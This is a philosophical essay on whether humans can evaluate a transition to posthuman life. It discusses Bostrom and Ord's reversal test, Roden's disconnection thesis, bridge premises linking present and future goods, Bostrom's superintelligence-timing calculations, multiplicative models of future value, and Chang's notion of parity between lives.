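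People can often give a reason for keeping things as they are. Evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. The metric system is better than American units, but the cost of switching might still outweigh the benefit. If a treatment made everyone four inches taller, we would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs and some other objections. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage in everyone, and a permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Surely we should use the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will end up cleverer than they were at the start. If it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, it seems we should have welcomed the same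 increase in intelligence without the poison.

Holm thinks that the charge of bias fails against someone who turns down an unknowable future. A biased person misjudges the alternative, but if nobody can know anything about its value, there is no correct judgment to miss. This seems right as far as it goes, and Bostrom and Ord's account of the reversal test gives him some support. They designed the test for a continuous quantity that can go up or down, but becoming posthuman changes many things at once, and it isn't clear what the opposite change would be.

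They also admit in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes. In the example with the peaks, a change of 10 points in either direction gives an interval 20 points wide, which is certain to contain a peak, so it would not be surprising if a large move were bad in both directions. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize.

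Bostrom and Ord's best answer is in another footnote, where they imagine a series of poisonings. Each time, people use a therapy to offset the damage and end up cleverer when the poison fades. Average intelligence eventually reaches a level far above today's, and Bostrom and Ord ask at which point anyone should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. This is a good challenge to anyone who accepts small enhancements and rejects large ones. But there might be a peak along the way, beyond which further gains in intelligence would make things worse, and someone starting out can't tell whether there is one. The argument also depends on people taking small steps and assessing the results after each one, which a sudden transition would not allow.

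Bostrom and Ord go further and count uncertainty in favor of enhancement. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of ours, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, humor or science, so we may be missing goods just as great. The example shows that great unforeseen benefits are possible. But the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or factory farms either, and the people judging the outcome are the descendants who happened to inherit the gains. To count uncertainty in favor of change, Bostrom and Ord would have to show that unforeseen benefits are likely to outweigh unforeseen harms, which nobody can do when the future is unknowable.

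Holm's defense protects people who say they know nothing about posthuman life, but not people who say it would be lonely or unequal. The latter have made a forecast, so it is fair to ask whether they would welcome a change in the opposite direction.

### The duty to account for posthumans

Holm's dilemma is a problem for people who want to bring about the singularity, while Roden describes a problem for everyone whose work might contribute to something similar, whether or not they want it to. He assumes only that technology could one day make some descendants of present humans no longer human. The change might be slow and need not involve superhuman intelligence.

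People who might cause such a change can either try to *account* for posthumans, by working out whether creating them would be good or bad, or *discount* them and consider only the effects on humans. Roden thinks discounting is irresponsible because the stakes are very high and posthumans would result from our actions and technology. But accounting may be impossible. He calls this double bind the posthuman impasse.

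He doubts that we could account for posthumans, and not only because they would be cleverer than us. A swarm of small processing units, for example, might have experiences without any sense of a single self that has them. It might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse for it. Much of our ethics would be hard to apply to such a being. Liberals, for instance, value each person's capacity to form and revise a view of what makes life good, and it is unclear what this could mean for a mind that doesn't take itself to be anyone in particular.

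If humans had an essence, a set of properties that nothing could lack and still be human, we might be able to judge a posthuman future in advance. We could define each kind of posthuman by the essential property it had lost, and then ask how bad the loss was. If the ability to deliberate morally were essential to being human, for example, we could say that posthumans without it had lost something of great value. Roden compares this method with negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not. He doubts that such essences exist, because they seem to play no part in scientific explanations of how living things or societies arise.

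However, we can judge a loss without deciding whether the lost property was essential to being human. Blind people are as human as anyone else, but we still know quite a lot about what people lose when they go blind. If we learned that some technology would remove its users' capacity for affection, we could count that against the technology whatever the truth about human nature. Roden's objection does rule out learning what posthumans lack merely by thinking about the word "posthuman".

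### Leaving the Wide Human

Roden proposes a test of membership instead of an essence. People live in a network that also contains their tools, languages, laws, cities and domestic animals. A city would decay without people to maintain it, and few people could do long division without written numerals that others had invented. Roden calls this network the Wide Human. Anything that depends on it to keep functioning and also contributes to it is "widely human", including toothbrushes and mobile phones. Members of *Homo sapiens* are "narrowly human" as well.

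A wide descendant is anything that comes from the network, or from an earlier wide descendant, through a process involving technology. It could be a genetically altered child, an uploaded mind or a robot. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

- technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human, or
- it is itself a wide descendant of something that has left in this way.

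On Roden's account, a colony of fairly stupid machines might be posthuman if it had come to mine its own materials and build its own replacements, because it could then operate independently of human society. A brilliant AI that people have to power and repair is not posthuman, and neither is a woman with an artificial heart and a doubled memory who still teaches at the local school. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, adds that only agents can disconnect from human society in this way, since otherwise every phone in a landfill would count as posthuman.

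The definition applies to very different beings, so we can't infer from it what any of them would be like. We would need to know which technology had produced them and how, and Roden argues that we can't know this in advance either. Until somebody builds a working prototype, we can't be sure that a technology is feasible. Many different technologies might lead to disconnection, and there are no earlier cases to learn from.

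He concludes that disconnection is probably an instance of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls diachronic emergence. A feature is emergent in this sense if it results from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the process's initial state, so the only way to discover it is to let the process run. If he is right, we can't predict the morally important features of posthumans before disconnection occurs. After the first case, we could use what we had observed to predict others of the same type.

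The conclusion is too strong, because we might be able to infer some morally important features of a disconnection's result in advance without knowing which technology will cause it. The Game of Life, a standard illustration of emergence, is a computer model in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. In general, people can find out what a starting pattern will turn into only by running the program, but they can tell from the rules alone that no pattern ever spreads faster than one cell per step. Similarly, we might be unable to predict the course of a disconnection in detail but still be confident that, for instance, beings built to copy themselves as fast as possible would compete with us for land and energy.

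Roden allows that humans may come to understand posthumans. He argues that if there is no human essence, then no essence sets a fixed limit on human understanding, and that the technology that created posthumans might also create intermediaries who could think as both humans and posthumans do. On his view, a posthuman future may be nearly opaque today but become intelligible later to people who live alongside posthumans or join them.

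### Making posthumans in order to judge them

To escape the impasse, Roden argues that we have an interest in accounting for posthumans and can do so properly only once some exist. He concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves. In an extended abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he argues more boldly that anything less than a commitment to engineering posthumanity would be an "uninformed rejection of its value". He adds that it would be better to become posthuman than to watch, because those who changed might be able to shape posthuman life.

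The commitment would be as uninformed as the rejection. The argument also seems to leave out our reason for wanting to account for posthumans. Roden says that we have a duty to evaluate the results of our technology so that we can improve the chances of a good outcome and avoid a bad one. A chemist who is thinking of adding a compound she has invented to the water supply has a duty to find out what it does to people. She can't fulfil that duty by adding it and observing the effects. If she has no safer way to find out, and no pressing need to use the compound, she shouldn't add it.

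Roden anticipates an objection of this kind, based on the precautionary principle. Every version of the principle places a heavier burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause extensive harm than on those who object. Disconnection might go very badly, so those who want it would have to show that it won't. They can't show this if its important features emerge only as the process runs. On this view, it is wrong to make posthumans in order to evaluate them.

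He replies that the strictest version of the principle, which forbids any technology with uncertain long-term effects, is self-defeating. It rules out nearly every technology, but it also rules out giving technology up, because we depend on it so heavily that abandoning it could be disastrous. A sensible version would require reasonable evidence of possible harm before anyone took precautions. But if disconnection is emergent, that evidence won't be available until some technology is about to cause it. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen that the formal logic of Boole and Frege would lead to programming languages. He argues that even cautious people must therefore put themselves in a position to recognize dangerous technologies, and that trying to create posthumans is compatible with this.

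Roden's criticism of the strictest version is convincing, but the rest of his reply doesn't prove as much as he wants. Being able to recognize that a technology is about to cause a disconnection is different from letting it do so. If the evidence arrives when the process is "poised", as Roden puts it, a cautious person can continue research until then and stop. His reply supports building and studying prototypes, but it gives no reason to let a disconnection happen.

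Perhaps nobody would notice that they had come so close. As a review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts it, we might realize we had crossed a bridge only when we looked back from the other side. Precaution requires some control over the process, which we may not have, because technical advances come from so many unexpected directions. This is a serious problem for precaution, but it is equally a problem for anyone who wants to create posthumans on purpose. If we can't tell which technologies lead to disconnection, we don't know which ones to pursue.

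In the extended abstract, Roden also replies that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, which we can't know here. That standard is too high. Someone holding an unfamiliar mushroom doesn't know the worst it could do, but they know that some mushrooms kill people, which is reason enough not to eat it. Roden himself says disconnection could lead to the rapid extinction of all humans. That might not be the worst case, but it is bad enough to justify taking care.

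### Knowledge that comes too late

Information is useful for a decision only if it arrives in time to change it. Suppose that the transition is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and that having no transition is worth 0. If we go ahead without knowing which, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. If we could find out first, we would go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. So the information is worth 50. But if we can find out only by going ahead, and can't go back, the expected value of going ahead is still 0. We will learn the answer too late to affect our choice, so the information is worth nothing for this decision. In an opaque case nobody could assign these values, but the information would still come too late.

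Some people would also value an understanding of posthuman life for its own sake, as astronomers value knowing about galaxies that nobody will ever visit. That seems a real reason to want the knowledge, and it might justify a volunteer in taking a grave risk with her own life. It is much harder to see how it could justify imposing the same risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it.

The knowledge could also help others. If a small group became posthuman, the rest of us could see how it went and then decide whether to follow, which fits the idea that one case would help us predict others. I think this is the best form of the argument, but the disconnection thesis makes such an experiment hard to run safely. By definition, posthumans can keep going without the human network. If we could end the experiment just by withdrawing power and repairs, its subjects would still depend on us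 and so would not yet be posthuman. We could try to end it by force, just as a government can have wolves shot even though they don't depend on people. But we might fail, or we might succeed and find that we had killed beings whose lives mattered a great deal.

Witnesses might not learn much, either. In the 2018 paper, Roden admits that the disconnection thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. He also describes a "hyperplastic" agent, which could alter its own structure in any way it liked. If facts about the mind can't be inferred from physical facts, such an agent could never work out what it would believe or want after a given alteration, so it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. We might not recognize it as an agent. Roden presents it as an ideal limit that may be impossible to reach, but if anything close to it could exist, we might create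 posthumans and still be unable to judge them. He nevertheless holds that we can evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about, and he recognizes that this leaves no way to deliberate first.

Roden also allows that disconnection might happen by degrees. Some people might acquire new ways of thinking while keeping enough of the old ones to talk to their neighbors and report how the change had affected them. If their reports were informative, we could begin to judge posthuman life before anyone had left the human network and become posthuman.

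## What an argument must assume about the difference between before and after

Suppose a woman gradually becomes posthuman and describes the changes to her old neighbors. She no longer sleeps, she remembers every conversation she has ever had, and she has lost interest in food. The neighbors now know how her life differs from theirs, but to decide whether it is better, they also need a view about what sleep, memory and food are worth.

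The fact that a future life would be very different from ours doesn't show that it would be better or worse. If one life is very different from another, the second is just as different from the first, so inferring "better" from "very different" would imply that each life is better than the other, which is impossible. The same goes for "worse". Nor does it follow that the two lives are incomparable. A mind that spent a thousand years in agony, without memory, language or a body, would be about as unlike us as anything could be, yet its life would plainly be worse than an ordinary human one.

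In its bare form, an argument for welcoming the transition goes like this:

1. Life after the transition will differ from life now in a certain way.
2. A life that differs from ours in that way is better than ours.
3. So life after the transition will be better than life now.

A pessimist replaces "better" with "worse", and someone who thinks no ranking exists replaces it with "incomparable". Step 2 is a bridge premise, an assumption that links what has value now to what would have value afterwards. Everyone who reaches a verdict needs one, whether or not they state it. Often they can defend only the claim that the difference is an improvement *other things being equal*. They must then show that nothing else gets worse by enough to cancel the gain.

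Bostrom considers an opponent who thinks no bridge premise could be true. The opponent argues that a clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, because a thriving clover thrives just as much as a thriving rhododendron, and that the same may hold for humans and posthumans. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only metaphorically, while people's interests depend partly on what they care about, or would care about in other conditions. This reply is fair, but it shows only that some bridge premise might be true. Five such premises are common, and they require very different amounts of knowledge.

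### More of the same goods

The least demanding premise for an optimist is that the future will contain more of the goods we already know. Someone who relies on it must know that those goods will survive the transition, that there will be more of them, and that the extra will still add value. They needn't predict events or imagine posthuman experience. They can even lack concepts for much of what the future contains, as long as they have reason to think that the rest won't cancel the gain. Only an opaque future defeats the premise outright, because nobody can know whether any good survives into it.

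Bostrom uses this premise in part of his 2008 argument that some posthuman lives would be very good. He defines a posthuman as anyone with at least one important capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and people). By this definition, a woman who still played tennis at 300 would be posthuman even if she thought and felt exactly as we do. The case for a longer healthspan is persuasive partly because such a life is hardly strange.

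Much of the evidence comes from people's choices. In one survey that Bostrom cites, 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly and avoid alcohol. He suspects that people give the answer that sounds wise until the question resembles a real decision. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. These patients could judge well what another year at 85 was worth, but they knew no more than anyone else about life at 400.

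Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns the same premise into a calculation. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, they can expect another 40 years on average. If the launch goes well, medicine that stops ageing gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the probability of disaster is *x*, launching raises life expectancy if

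(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom then gives each year of life a quality weight, *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the two life expectancies, the condition becomes

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*L*₀) / (*q*₁*L*₁)

The table shows how high the risk of disaster can be before launching stops paying off.

| Quality of a year after the launch | If people then live 1,400 years | If people then live 60 years |
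|---|---|---|
| Half as good as now | 94.3% | Launching never pays |
| As good as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

With the longer lifespan, quality hardly matters. Even at a 50% risk of disaster, launching would be the better choice if a year afterwards were worth only 6% of a year now. So nearly all the value in this model comes from length, meaning more of the same good. The quality weight allows for the possibility that each year might also be better, but Bostrom treats it as an input and doesn't derive it from any account of posthuman life. He also assumes that both weights are positive, so the model leaves out futures in which people survive and wish they hadn't. Anyone who fears such a future has to add it to the model.

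In a fuller version, people can wait while researchers make the launch safer, though some of them will die in the meantime. The best time to launch is then

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk of disaster, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 9.4 years. To include quality, we multiply *m*₁ by *q*₀/*q*₁. Even if life afterwards were infinitely better than now, the best wait would shrink only to 9.1 years. Once the future is attractive enough, almost everything depends on people's chances of reaching it, and making it still more attractive changes little.

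A year may also matter less to someone who already has a thousand. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He borrows a figure from health economics, which has the value of a life growing as its length to the power 0.74. In the simplest model, that lowers the threshold from 97% to about 93%. He rejects the more radical idea that further years add no value after about seventy, because he thinks people find it plausible mainly when they associate old age with illness and loneliness. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that he had left out other important factors.

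### The same goods at levels no human reaches

A longer life might just contain more years like the ones we know, but a posthuman composer might write music better than anyone has ever heard. To count that music as a gain, we have to assume that the value of a good keeps rising beyond the levels anyone has tested. This assumption can hold even if the higher levels are unimaginable. Someone with a poor ear, for example, can reasonably believe that a better ear would be worth having without being able to imagine what they would hear. But the assumption fails if the higher levels are inconceivable, because then nobody could say what they were higher levels of.

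Bostrom argues for the premise by looking at people near the top of the human range of ability. An extra $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but musically gifted people seem, if anything, keener than others to become more musical. Some of this is due to fame and money, but he expects that in lifelong solitary confinement with books and instruments, gifted people would work at developing their abilities at least as hard as others would. If improvement is still worth having at the top of the human range, it would be odd for it to stop being worth having just above that range.

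He offers this as personal observation and acknowledges one problem with it. Talented people may have become talented because they wanted to be, in which case their eagerness is weak evidence of what talent is worth. The argument is also safer for small increases than for large ones. Even if a capacity is worth having just above the human range, its value could peak further up and then fall, which is also why the reversal test was hard to apply to large changes.

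A greater capacity may not improve a person's life. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, borrows the example of Cynthia, who has exceptional empathy and could have been a fine social worker. Instead, she is a con artist who sells nonexistent properties to retired people. Bostrom anticipates this kind of objection. He calls a capacity valuable if it would *normally* improve a life, as money does, even though it sometimes gets people robbed and murdered.

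Bostrom stipulates a society of posthumans that suits its members roughly as well as ours suits us, and says that this is not a prediction. The stipulation is fair in an argument about possible lives, but anyone who wants to judge the actual future must show that its society will suit its members that well, which requires some idea of its institutions.

### New goods

The future might also contain goods that nobody has had. Bostrom thinks there may be valuable emotions that the human brain can't produce, and compares us with children who don't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. He also argues that beings with posthuman capacities could live in vastly more ways than we can, so it would be surprising if our small range contained all the best ones. Similarly, a tribe that had never left its narrow valley could reasonably suppose that the country beyond the mountains held great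 riches.

This argument doesn't require anyone to describe the new goods, so it works even if they are inconceivable. But it has the same weakness as the example of the *Australopithecus* tribe, since the new possibilities may include bad things as well as good ones. To show that the future will be better, an optimist needs to know how posthumans will come to live one way rather than another. That will be very hard to know if we can't conceive of most of the options, so inconceivability defeats the claim that the future will be better, but not the weaker claim that it could be.

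It is also unclear how something we can't conceive of could be good for us. Bostrom mentions a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and fully acquainted with it. On this view, an unknown emotion could already be among your values, just as a piece of music you have never heard could be. The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects that the same theory could lead us to reject values we hold now. We also can't use the theory to check whether an emotion is valuable until someone has felt it. Bostrom says that his argument is not a proof and that further information could overturn it.

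### Vaccari's critique

Vaccari thinks none of this gives us a reason to become posthuman. He argues that we can judge posthuman life to be better only if it continues something we value, and only if enough people share the values we judge by. Someone who has never been kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, since they may know that it is safe and that they like flying. Nobody can reason this way about a condition they don't understand.

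His main objection is that nobody can calculate what posthumanity would be like. It would result from countless decisions by people with different values, living in different cultures, and those decisions might well make our descendants more varied than we are. So a person who endorses posthumanity doesn't know what they are endorsing, and Vaccari holds that "unknowns cannot be reasons". He finds four accounts of value in Bostrom's writings, any of which might have provided a foundation, and rejects them all:

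- *Value for the individual.* We can sometimes tell which of two lives would be better for the person living it, but we can't extend such comparisons reliably over generations of further changes.
- *Intrinsic value.* Even if memory is good in itself, it doesn't follow that more memory is better, and someone could have many intrinsic goods and still be miserable.
- *Shared value.* Transhumanists call their values universal, but these mostly reflect the outlook of educated, wealthy people in rich countries.
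- *Absolute value.* Bostrom drew a diagram in which animals, humans and posthumans have access to different regions of one space of possible ways of being. Vaccari answers that nothing in the diagram makes any point in that space better than any other.

Some of these objections target a bigger claim than Bostrom makes in the 2008 essay. The demand for shared values also seems too strong. A doctor can know that it is good to cure a child's blindness without a theory of value that every culture accepts. And we can have a reason to choose something we don't fully understand if we know something about it, as when a patient agrees to an operation without understanding how it is done.

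But Vaccari is right that we can't forecast how good the collective result would be. Even if some posthuman lives would be excellent, the result would depend on a vast number of unpredictable choices. He applies the same standard to pessimists, who can't reject enhancement merely by predicting that it would lead to an appalling posthuman future.

### Goods that outrank ours

Bostrom begins the 2008 essay with the philosopher George Berkeley's remark that if we knew what it was to be an angel for an hour, we would return even to the brightest throne in this world with more loathing than we now feel for a dungeon. Taken literally, the remark suggests a good so high that no amount of our goods could match it. Bostrom's conclusion doesn't depend on such a good, because a life can be extremely worthwhile without outranking ours in this way. But the claim that posthuman joys would make all human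 happiness count for nothing does assume that some goods outrank any amount of others. So does the pessimist's claim that something about being human outranks any amount of posthuman pleasure.

Because the improvements in Bostrom's story are gradual, it is hard to see where this outranking could begin. Suppose that ten small steps lead from today's music to the music of the far future, and that at each step five hours of the slightly worse music are worth one hour of the slightly better. Then 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) hours of today's music are worth one hour of the best. That is over a thousand years of listening, but still finite. If no amount of today's music would be enough, then at some step the slightly better music must outrank any amount of the slightly worse.

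A believer in higher goods can accept that there is such a threshold. But to use the premise, they have to know that the threshold exists and that the future lies beyond it, and the obvious evidence would come from people who have experienced both sides. Unimaginability is therefore a much more serious problem here than for the claim that better music would be worth having. It may defeat the premise unless someone can argue for the threshold without relying on experience.

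The premise also has odd consequences for choice. If one good is infinitely better than another, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the better good has a greater expected value than the certainty of the lesser one. Someone who acted on this would give up everything we have for almost any chance of becoming an angel.

### Goods that would not survive

Pessimists more often start from what we would lose. They might argue, for example, that courage depends on danger, or that family love depends on the long helplessness of human children, and that the transition would remove these conditions. They need to know a lot about the present but only one thing about the future, namely that the good will be gone. So they may be able to identify a loss even if the future is unpredictable, unimaginable and largely inconceivable, though not if it is opaque. But to call the future worse overall, they also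 need to know that nothing in it makes up for the loss, which is hard to know if many of its goods are inconceivable.

*Rescuing conservatism*, by the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. On this view, someone can resist a change without showing that the future would be less valuable than the present. Suppose a museum melts down a fine statue to cast a slightly better one. The museum's collection is now more valuable, but the curators seem to have done something wrong. They treated the statue as if it mattered only for how much value it had, so that anything more valuable could replace it.

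A review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other* sets out three grounds for the bias. A thing can matter because of its relation to particular people, as a wedding ring does. It can matter as the particular valuable thing it is, the ground Cohen mostly discusses. And we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them. Any of these grounds might apply to friendships, languages or the human species. If someone offered to replace your oldest friend overnight with a kinder and wittier person, you would have a reason to refuse even if you knew nothing else about the replacement.

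The bias is not absolute, though. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how far we should honor it when it conflicts with other truths. Suppose we should keep an existing good unless its replacement is worth at least three times as much. We would still have to estimate the replacement's value, and the less we can know about the future, the harder that is.

The bias also doesn't count against every transition. It is no reason to keep cancer, or to refuse new goods that leave the old ones in place. Bostrom describes a person who gains posthuman capacities slowly, chooses each step, and keeps her memories and many of her relationships. Cohen would have less reason to object to this than to a sudden replacement of humanity by something else.

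Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who care only about producing the most value can explain many cases in which it seems wrong to replace a valuable thing with one that looks better. They can count an old statue's historical significance as part of its value, in which case the newer statue may not be better. By contrast, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022) distinguishes three ways of justifying the intuition against replacement and favors one called object-affecting conservatism.

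Even if Cohen's bias toward existing valuable things is justified, it gives us no reason to think that a posthuman future would be worse, though it may give us a reason not to bring one about. After the transition, posthuman friendships and works of art would be the existing valuable things. Posthumans who shared the bias would refuse to exchange them for ours, and their refusal and ours could both be reasonable.

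### When one flaw can spoil the rest

Someone who accepts several bridge premises still has to say how the different goods combine. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, asks how much of the future's potential value we would get if we merely avoided catastrophe. In one of the essays, "No Easy Eutopia", Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that we might get very little of it. (A eutopia is a future at least 90% as good as the best one we could feasibly achieve.)

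"No Easy Eutopia" gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two, and anything above 0.5 is "mostly great". The paper's "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace with the Earth's environment restored, seems to qualify.

A radically transformed world could have a serious flaw that its inhabitants didn't notice. They might own vast numbers of digital minds whose lives could have gone much better. Or they might misunderstand well-being and fill the galaxy with blissful beings who know and achieve nothing. That outcome would be extremely good if only pleasure matters, but it might lose almost all of its potential value if knowledge and friendship matter too.

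To show how one flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Its average is 0.78, which sounds good, but its value is

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.02

If we raise the one bad score from 0.03 to 0.9, the average rises only to 0.93, but the product rises to 0.64, about thirty times what it was.

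They also consider what happens if the scores are random. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is still 0.5, but the expected product is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48. If 0.48 is the standard for the best feasible future, about 1.5% of futures get at least halfway to it.

Whether mostly great futures are rare depends on the moral view we use to judge them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view "easygoing" if it rates many different futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it rates only a few that highly. As a rough test, they consider futures in which humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcome. A view is fussy if it implies that fewer than about 1% of these futures would be mostly great.

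The view that freedom and material abundance are nearly enough is easygoing, while the view that value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, without limit, is fussy. On the fussy view, a mostly great future would have to use almost all the resources within reach for something very specific. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy, although they consider only views on which we can compare every pair of outcomes.

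The multiplication is a bridge premise, supported mainly by analogies, such as the way severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going well. But some goods may add up instead, so that a world with little artistic diversity loses only the value of that diversity. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction. If scores could be negative, the scores of two terrible features would multiply to give a positive value.

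A future that falls far short of the best can still be much better than the present, so even an optimist with exacting standards can welcome the transition. MacAskill can therefore consistently say both that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like and that most futures would fall well short of them. But if goods do multiply, partial knowledge is much less useful. Suppose that ten factors matter, each scored from 0 to 1, and that we know nine of them will score 0.9 but can't conceive of the tenth. The value of the future must lie between 0.81 and 0.91 if it is the average of the ten scores, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.39 if it is their product.

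## Whether very different kinds of life can be ranked

When Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply scores for happiness, freedom and diversity, they assume that any two futures can be placed on a single scale. That assumption is doubtful when comparing an ordinary human life with the life of a mind that copies itself and never sleeps.

### Better, worse, equal or on a par

One thing can be better than another only in some respect. "Mozart was better than Michelangelo" has no definite meaning until someone adds "as a musician" or "at chess". The natural way to compare lives is by how well each goes for the one living it. This standard may not apply to some posthumans. If a swarm of processing units has no self for whom things could go well or badly, it makes no sense to ask whether it is better off than we are.

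Where the respect does apply, most philosophers have assumed that two things we can compare must be related in one of three ways: the first is better, the first is worse, or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues for a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". This gives five possibilities for a human life and a posthuman one:

- The posthuman life is *better*.
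- The posthuman life is *worse*.
- They are *equally good*, so that any improvement to one, however small, makes it the better of the two.
- They are *on a par*: neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable.
- They are *incomparable*: no relation of better, worse, equal or par holds between them.

Parity sounds odd because it is hard to see what "comparable" could mean if neither thing is better and they are not equal. Chang answers that two things are comparable if we can truly say how they stand to each other, and not only how they don't. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to seem equally creative. But we can hardly call them incomparable in creativity, since both were plainly far more creative than a bad sculptor.

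### The small-improvement test

Let H be a human life of eighty happy years. Let P be a posthuman life of six hundred years, spent in a group of minds that share most of their thoughts. Suppose you think hard about both and conclude that neither is better. Now let P+ be the same as P with one more pleasant afternoon. The argument continues like this:

1. Neither H nor P is better than the other.
2. P+ is better than P.
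3. P+ is not better than H.
4. So H and P are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good lives must also be better than the other. Step 3 is plausible because a single afternoon seems too small to settle a choice between such different lives. If all this is right, H and P are either on a par or incomparable.

But step 3 says that P+ *isn't* better than H, and we might only be entitled to say that we can't *tell* whether it is. If you add a dollar to one of two sealed envelopes of cash, you still can't tell which holds more, though one may. Chang tries to rule out ignorance with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. You taste both, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you,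 so it is hard to see what you could be missing. But nobody has experienced posthuman life, so a sceptic can always say that P is far better or far worse than H and that we don't know it.

Chang has another version of the argument that does not rely on knowing either item well. It starts with a posthuman life clearly worse than H and adds pleasant afternoons, one at a time, until the life is clearly better than H. If one afternoon can't turn a worse life into a better one, then some life along the way, P*, is neither better nor worse than H. P* can't be equal to H, because then adding half an afternoon would make it better than H and removing half an afternoon would make it worse, yet those two lives differ by only one afternoon. This version does assume that some posthuman lives are clearly better than H and some clearly worse, which someone who thinks the two kinds of life are never comparable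 would reject.

Vagueness might also explain the result. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and for some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes philosophers, including John Broome, who think "better than" is vague in the same way in hard cases. On their view, it is neither true nor false that P is better than H, and no fourth relation is needed.

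If we cannot rank the two lives merely because we are ignorant, one of them might be a terrible mistake. If the lives are on a par, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account implies that it is reasonable to prefer either, so a person who becomes posthuman and a neighbor who declines could both be choosing well.

### Lions, wildebeest and unknown weights

Holm uses lions and wildebeest to illustrate the problem of comparing different kinds of life. A lion's life and a wildebeest's life can each go well or badly, but it is hard to say which kind of life is better. We might try to decide by imagining ourselves as each animal in turn, but Holm thinks this method has limits that are easy to reach. A person who imagines grazing all day is likely to imagine being bored, but that is a human reaction and little evidence of what grazing is like for a wildebeest.

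Christine Korsgaard, in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, suggests a deeper reason to doubt such rankings. She holds that goodness is "tethered," meaning that whatever is good must be good *for* someone, and that there is no further point of view from which to rank those for whom things are good. According to The New York Review of Books, she responds to the claim that human lives are more valuable than animal lives by asking to whom. Your life matters more to you than to a rabbit, and the reverse is true of the rabbit's life.

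This is a good objection to saying that posthumans would *matter* more than we do. It is less clearly an objection to saying that one creature is *better off* than another. A rabbit with its leg in a trap is surely worse off than a healthy child at play, and we can say so without deciding which of them matters more.

In reply to the comparative problem, the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that if two kinds of being share enough capacities, such as those for friendship and understanding, we can compare their lives by how far they exercise those capacities. Holm answers that we still wouldn't know how much weight to give each capacity.

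A small calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose that only friendship and understanding matter, each scored out of 10, and that friendship has weight *w* (between 0 and 1) and understanding has weight 1 − *w*. A human life scores 8 for friendship and 4 for understanding, while a posthuman life scores 5 and 9. Then the human life is worth

8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*

and the posthuman life is worth

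5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

The human life is better if *w* is above 0.625 and worse if *w* is below it. Someone who has no idea what *w* is can't rank the two lives.

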